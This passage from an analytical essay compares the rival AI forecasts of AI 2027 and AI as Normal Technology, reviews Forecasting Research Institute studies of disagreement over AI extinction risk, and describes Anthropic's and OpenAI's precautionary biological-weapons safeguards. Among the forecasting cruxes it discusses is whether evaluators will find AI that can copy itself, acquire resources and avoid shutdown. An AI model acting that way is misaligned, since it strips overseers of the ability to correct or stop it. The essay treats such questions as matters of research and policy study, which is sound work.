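Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. This is consistent, since they were writing about AI's impact rather than its abilities, but it makes their account hard to test, as Team B's account of Soviet aims had been. When the other side asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they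 consider such scenarios meaningful only to people who already expect a sudden transformation.

### What they agreed on

In July 2025 some of the authors met for two days at a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre. They tried to find a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then drafted the article that Asterisk published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It sets out eleven points of agreement.

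Several concern "strong AGI", an AI system that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

| Subject | Agreed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology and spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI | If it arrives within ten years, the world will not be normal | Whether a laboratory could build it without years of feedback from the real world |
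| Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI | AI will probably soon match experts on most existing ones | How much this shows about real jobs |
| Reliability | AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years or take much longer |
| Alignment, or making AI act as people intend | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
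| Automated AI research | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause such a burst |

The other five points are that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that its spread through the economy is generally good, that current systems must not control anything critical, that governments need more technical expertise, and that developers should face audits and disclose their safety measures. The policy points are valuable because they do not depend on who is right about the future. The forecasts are less impressive as a compromise, since the two sides agreed about the next few years partly because the *AI 2027* authors expected most of the changes to come later.

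All five authors agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the three from *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". A year later, those three had changed their minds.

### Whether "AI 2027" meant 2027

According to Asterisk, when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031. All three therefore thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings", in which they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

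The most likely year for an event can fall well before the median. Suppose a project has three stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of taking one year, a 30 per cent chance of taking two and a 20 per cent chance of taking four. The most likely total is four years, but the median is six. A writer who tells the story by choosing the most likely length for each stage will describe a three-year project, which has only a 12.5 per cent chance of happening.

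*AI 2027* was also written forward, one period at a time, which could have produced the same bias. Lifland gave a different account of the dates in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, saying that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that a specific hypothesis may be useful even if it is unlikely. A detailed scenario is therefore closest to a possibility estimate, although its authors may believe that something broadly like it is probable.

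AI 2027 did encourage readers to take it as a firm prediction. Its introduction opened with "We predict", called the scenario the authors' "best guess" and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. It also called the scenario one of many possible futures and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But the title included the year without the authors' median forecasts. Prospect, a British magazine, counted Kokotajlo among the "AI prophets". Readers of the Rumsfeld Commission's report had likewise remembered "five years" and forgotten the condition attached to it. Printing the median forecasts under the title in April would have prevented much of the confusion.

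### How the dates moved

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a new milestone, the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November the project was emphasising a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

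| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Dates for different milestones are not directly comparable, but the dates for the automated coder moved more than a year earlier in one update. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also graded their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the critical year of 2027 runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, the critical period would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027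 to mid-2029.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. They acknowledged that they had been wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects in mid-2026, and that a survey showed no increase in public attention to AI. Few forecasters publish as much of this useful self-criticism. But expressing the result as a pace makes the scenario hard to refute, because slow progress only lengthens its timeline. They also check whether events are going in a different direction altogether, but they have not said how slow a pace would count against the scenario.

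The August update also changed the assumptions behind the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues found that some of them had been forecasting what would happen, while others had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress. Because these forecasts are conditional, a reader who wants the actual probability of superhuman AI by a given year also needs to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

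The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

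Forecasters should change their minds when they are this surprised, and the authors said openly that they had written the update quickly. However, METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors checked the result with simpler methods, most of which also pointed to 2027, but two of these used surveys or figures from Anthropic, the company METR had studied. The methods agree partly because they share evidence. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research had lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures. That effect may really have jumped in three months, or one of the two estimates may be badly wrong. An independent team should try to find out which, because so much of the forecast depends on the answer.

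### The other side's movement

Narayanan and Kapoor also changed their views, but they published no dates, so readers cannot plot the changes in the same way. In 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal technology framework as correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

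In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's November update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research group that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They wrote that they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. Self-improvement is thus closer to being a crux for both sides.

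### How well the evidence separates the two accounts

Few of the impressive results since April 2025 are strongly diagnostic, because both accounts allow for most of them.

| Development by late 2026 | On the *AI 2027* account | On the normal technology account | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff report that AI makes coding four times as fast | Expected by early 2026 | Compatible, since coding is easy to check | Weakly |
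| AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | Expected by 2027 | Surprising, though not ruled out | Moderately |
| Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year | Expected | Surprisingly fast adoption | Moderately, for software |
| Expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents | Compatible until 2027 | Expected | Weakly |
| AI forecasts resemble those of a leading human forecaster | Expected | Compatible | Weakly |

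The coding figures come from surveys in which Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times seven months later. The two surveys used different sampling and averaging methods, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees overestimate the effect. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2 times.

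Even a large speed-up in coding would not settle the dispute. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle in METR's more mixed set. The author had expected a factor of about four. Narayanan and Kapoor have emphasised this difference because much valuable work is hard to check. *AI 2027* can be defended on the grounds that a good deal of AI research is easy to check, so AI could speed up its own development before it can do most other jobs.

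METR's estimate bears more directly on self-improvement. Suppose a doubling of progress by late 2026 had a 30 per cent chance if *AI 2027* is right and a 10 per cent chance if *AI as Normal Technology* is right. A reader who began at even odds and accepts that the doubling happened should then give *AI 2027* a 75 per cent chance. If a flawed measurement would have produced the same report one time in ten when there was no doubling, the figure falls to 66 per cent. That is still a substantial change, but it applies mainly to what happens inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argued from the beginning that society would adapt slowly even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up".

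Revenue is better evidence of adoption in the outside world. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion about nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to distrust counts of users, but customers who pay this much are probably using the product seriously. The figures are evidence against slow adoption in software, but they tell us little about hospitals or courts, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected the longest delays.

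Kapoor and colleagues consider the rejected research papers a sign that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research. The result supports their emphasis on work that is hard to check. But *AI 2027* does not depict AI taking over research until 2027, so a failure in 2026 fits both accounts. If the agents still fail the same experiment at the end of 2027, the result will be much more informative.

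One of the few clear predictions Narayanan and Kapoor made was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, two AI systems gave an event a 7 and an 8.8 per cent chance, and a human expert gave it 5 to 10 per cent. Both AI forecasts fall within the expert's range, so they don't show AI outperforming people, and nobody will know for years whether they are right. The prediction is also becoming harder to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor count mastery of AI tools as part of human ability, so the people in any comparison could be using the AI they are competing against. The two sides would have to agree in advance which tools the people may use.

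Employment does not yet distinguish the two accounts either, because in the joint article both sides expected people still to be doing most jobs in early 2029. Either a fall in office vacancies or a healthy job market would be consistent with both. But the *AI 2027* side now forecasts AI that could automate all white-collar work by 2028. If outside obstacles are as weak as that side thinks, such AI should have visible effects on employment soon afterwards. If it exists and offices still look much the same several years later, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better case.

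Kokotajlo's earlier record gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In 2021 he published another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. They found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but its predictions about social effects mostly wrong in direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the second point. One scenario is a small sample, but it fits the pattern their theory implies.

### A comparison with 1976

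Neither the reply nor the joint article refers to Team B or the missile gap. *AI 2027* compares its scenario to the US military's war games over Taiwan. The 1976 Team B exercise is still a useful comparison, partly because the two disputes differ so much.

Team B attacked an official estimate and had instructions to make the more alarming case. The two groups of AI writers chose themselves, and neither speaks for an official consensus. This avoids the bias of an organiser picking only one kind of critic, but two confident groups can seem to represent the whole range of opinion when they may both be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a mix of the two accounts may be inconsistent, but parts of both could be true, since AI could easily transform its own research within two years and take decades to transform medicine.

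Most of the evidence is public, so outsiders can check the arguments as nobody could in 1976. The important exception is what happens inside the AI companies. Readers can't see how fast research is going there, which makes staff surveys and METR's estimate valuable. The greater transparency that the joint article calls for would help settle this part of the dispute as well as make AI safer.

The two sides in the AI dispute also handled their disagreement better than the teams of 1976 did. They debated one another repeatedly, wrote down what they agreed on and promised to develop measures that would show which future was arriving. Opposing groups of forecasters have gone further by attaching probabilities to such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would be much easier to judge if they did the same.

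In the AI dispute, a "Team C" like the one Garthoff wanted for the 1976 exercise might start by studying whether governments and companies will deliberately slow AI development. The AI Futures Project now leaves such a slowdown out of its forecasts, although its members want one. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people can shape what AI does, but give no probability that they will. The team could estimate how likely a slowdown is, how long it might last and which of the other disagreements would still matter if it happened.

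## Adversarial collaboration between forecasters who disagree on AI risk

The search for common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* began only after both had been published. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, instead starts by recruiting people who disagree. It asks them all the same questions and records their probabilities before and after they argue. Its most ambitious attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the questions and tests that would distinguish their views. The participants came to understand each other fairly well but still disagreed about as much as before.

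### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

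Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result could soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. That pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that these participants sincerely expect a few ordinary years and then disaster once AI surpasses people.

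Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from all causes at 0.4 per cent, and those who did it worst put it at 7 per cent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. Perhaps the people who best understood the other side were less worried. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those with typical views would score well even if they understood nobody.

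### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results thought that the two sides had not argued for long enough, or that the experts had not included people who could make the case for AI risk well. The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out whether they were right. The study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), had 11 people on each side. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of the concerned group.

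The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

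| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Median at the end | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Mean at the start | 0.54 per cent | 28.4 per cent |
| Mean at the end | 0.46 per cent | 23.8 per cent |
| Range at the end | 0.0001 to 2 per cent | 2.4 to 55 per cent |

The sceptics' median forecast rose but their mean fell, so they did not really move towards the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to take an interest. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without taking part, so nobody can tell how much of this small change came from the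 discussions.

### Measuring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers then calculated what each person's forecast should be after a "no".

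A useful crux must have a real chance of turning out either way, and the answer must matter. The researchers combined the two in a measure they called the value of information. It starts from a standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability *p*:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A forecaster's uncertainty about an event is zero when she puts its probability at 0 or 100 per cent, and largest at 50 per cent. The value of a question is her current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she expects to have after learning the answer. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If a "yes" would raise her forecast to 28 per cent, a "no" must lower it to 15.7 per cent, because 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × 0.157 = 0.20. Learning the answer would remove only about 2 per cent of her uncertainty,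 but that would have made the question one of the best in the study.

| Event by about 2030 | Median chance, sceptics | Median chance, concerned | Uncertainty removed, sceptics | Uncertainty removed, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters are over 90 per cent sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
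| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4 per cent a year | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn more from finding out that people it already trusted had changed their minds than from any other question due to be answered by 2030. The researchers think participants would take this as a sign of new evidence. But the median sceptic would not change their view at all if the safety researchers became less worried, so an answer to that question would probably widen the gap between the groups.

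Several popular topics were not cruxes. Whether the US government would require testing of AI systems made no difference to the median member of either group, and neither did faster American growth. Participants also estimated the chance of explosive growth, defined as growth of more than 15 per cent in the world economy in some year before 2070. The median was 43 per cent in the concerned group and 2 per cent in the sceptical group. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Even if economists settled how fast AI will make the economy grow, the two groups might be no closer to agreement.

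### How much the best crux explained

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate the question's effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptical | Yael, concerned | Gap |
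|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two estimates of the probability of a "yes" into a single figure of 22 per cent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the last two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the question would remove 5.35 per cent of the pair's disagreement.

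Nearly all of that comes from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing. If they do find these abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake barely reacts, so the two end up further apart. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the evaluators would find these abilities.

There is also a mathematical reason why no crux could be expected to narrow the gap much. Consistent forecasters cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction, because if they did, they should change them now. By Yael's own estimates, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, and it shrinks only if a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks. Similarly, a sceptic at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ending up above 1 per cent. A small expected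 change therefore does not prove that a question is unimportant, since an unlikely answer could still change someone's mind a great deal.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked whether there would be two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour, it was 17 per cent, which is below their starting forecast. Perhaps they had realised that such disasters would provoke a strong response, but a forecast that can move from above the starting figure to below it after an hour's thought is a poor guide to what people will believe in 2030.

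### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups disagreed because they had failed to engage with each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

Lack of engagement does not explain the disagreement well, because members of each group could summarise the other's best arguments about as its own members put them. The researchers call the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it persuasive. Differing expectations for 2030 also explained little of the disagreement, at least on the questions the researchers tried. They did not ask how people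 would react if several surprising events happened together.

The evidence that the two groups had different long-run expectations was better. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that difficulties with robotics, scarce training data and the many remaining tasks that still needed people would slow AI down. They also thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and saw no good reason why AI would have that goal.

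The groups came closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, which also included the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70 per cent | 60 per cent |

This is real agreement, and it shows that most sceptics did not think AI was safe. One of them called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk". The agreement is less helpful for deciding what to do now, because a danger that will probably arrive after 2100 leaves several generations to prepare. Also, nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years.

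The researchers also thought that deeper differences in worldview mattered, though they observed this in the discussions and did not test it. Sceptics usually reasoned that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants reasoned that many things must go right for it to survive. If five independent steps each have a 50 per cent chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 3 per cent when catastrophe requires all five, but about 97 per cent when survival requires all five. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and reach opposite conclusions because of how they set up the problem. No event due by 2030 would show which setup was right, so this difference may best explain why the cruxes were weak.

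### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
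| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

The experts did better on all four, giving the actual results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models were behind all these results, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Multiplying the four ratios would therefore overstate the evidence in the experts' favour, putting it at about 65 to 1.

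Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost more than either group expected, and the experts were further off. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

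Someone worried about AI could argue that people who were so wrong about its progress should not be trusted when they say it is safe. Senator Wallop reasoned the same way about the estimators' view of Soviet aims. The argument works for timing, because sceptics who expected most of the danger after 2100 should expect some of it sooner if AI is well ahead of their schedule. If their whole timetable moved a century earlier, their estimate of the chance of a bad outcome before 2100 would rise from 7.6 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

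Checking forecasts against results works much less well for extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, and their low estimates depended mainly on what goals AI would have and how people would respond. Test scores are weak evidence about either. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-range risk. The results therefore give good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI's abilities, but they do not show that the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent is closer to the truth than the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

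### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a larger group each month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes, made up of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. According to Aigazine, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms people at software engineering and independently solves major medical problems. They also expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by then, up from about 4 per cent.

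The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that also asked the panel about the issue dividing the rival scenarios, whether AI-driven research will cause an explosion in AI's abilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking again how AI would affect society by 2040. It had first asked this in summer 2025. Repeating questions makes it much harder for people to misremember their earlier views.

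People can still argue about what forecasts mean when they are written as probabilities. In February 2026 the institute described superforecasters as "bullish" about how soon AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report was far more nuanced than the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a financial interest in the dispute, but readers could check its complaint against the report.

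### Compared with a contest between two reports

The 2023 study avoided several faults of the earlier exercises. Team B's organisers had chosen critics from only one side, whereas this study had 11 participants on each side. All participants answered the same carefully defined questions, so they could not mistake a possibility for a probability or argue about different events. They also recorded in advance how particular evidence should change their minds, which the Rumsfeld Commission had not done for its five-year estimate.

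Choosing people from both ends of the debate leaves out those in the middle, and a study of 22 people cannot show how common either view is. The method is also expensive. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to analyse interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and similarly found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, not morals. This is a cheap way to map a debate, but it can't show how much anyone would change their mind. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses language models to break a forecasting question into parts and identify those on which forecasters would disagree. People would still have to test the suggestions, since even participants in the 2023 study proposed plausible cruxes that had no effect on the median member of either group.

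Agreement may be the wrong standard for success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 per cent said that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many thought they had learned under what conditions each theory held. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas the forecasters had to wait for events to test their views and until then could clarify their disagreement but not resolve it.

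An official who has to act before then has no single obvious way to combine the forecasts. The average of the final medians, 0.12 and 20 per cent, is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds, which the researchers used to combine forecasts of a crux, is equivalent to 1.7 per cent. With estimates this far apart, the choice of method matters more than most of the evidence the participants discussed.

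Most of the crux questions will have answers by the end of 2030. If evaluators have not found AI systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median concerned participant should lower their forecast of the risk from 25 to about 23 per cent. If evaluators have found such systems, the median sceptic should raise theirs from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The institute could then ask the same 22 people for new forecasts to see whether they have changed their minds as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt that they will, because concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered them within weeks when governments began to take notice.

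## Safety decisions made on what an AI system could do

AI developers have to choose safeguards for each new model without waiting until 2030 to learn which forecasters were right, and often before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protections against biological weapons because each thought its model might help a novice make one, though neither had established that its model could.

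### The standard in the companies' own words

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, ties stronger protections to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold in 2025 was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than an earlier model at some related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic activated the stronger protections because it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", as they are called, although it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold.

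The main protection was a set of classifiers. These are language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic wanted them ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, which had not come close to the threshold.

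This demand for proof of safety reversed the usual burden of proof. The analysts who studied Iraq's weapons in 2002 reversed it too, and that misled them because their job was to estimate what was true. A company choosing a precaution can reasonably demand proof of safety, as long as nobody later cites the precaution as evidence of danger.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High capability" anyway, and the *GPT-5* system card repeated the wording for the company's next major model. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, said the agent was the first model the company had put in this class. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a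 review on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the agent differently from those models, but outsiders could not easily tell what had changed.

### How the standard stood in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel ones. Anthropic also began releasing its strongest model to the public as Fable and to vetted organisations, with looser safeguards, as Mythos.

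| Model | Company's judgment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the need for stronger protections | Classifiers and tighter security |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of the dangerous capability | Treated as High capability |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models | Expanded biological safeguards on the public version |
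| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | The same expanded safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | The same expanded safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Below CB-2 | Vetted organisations only; safeguards on the public version |

The 2025 standard still applies at the lower threshold. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" recent models as passing it. In discussing the test results, the company concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, but it states in the summary at the front that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had established that the model crosses the threshold, when the company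 was treating it that way as a precaution.

Anthropic makes a firmer judgment at the higher threshold, but it does not base its actions on that judgment alone. It decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added safeguards anyway. It later applied the same safeguards to the public version of Mythos 5.1 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, to Opus 5.5 as well.

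Anthropic asked teams using Mythos 5.2 to write scientific plans in 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have put it above, and doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden advance before it happened.

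### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The models included Claude Opus 4, so the trial bore directly on Anthropic's decision in May.

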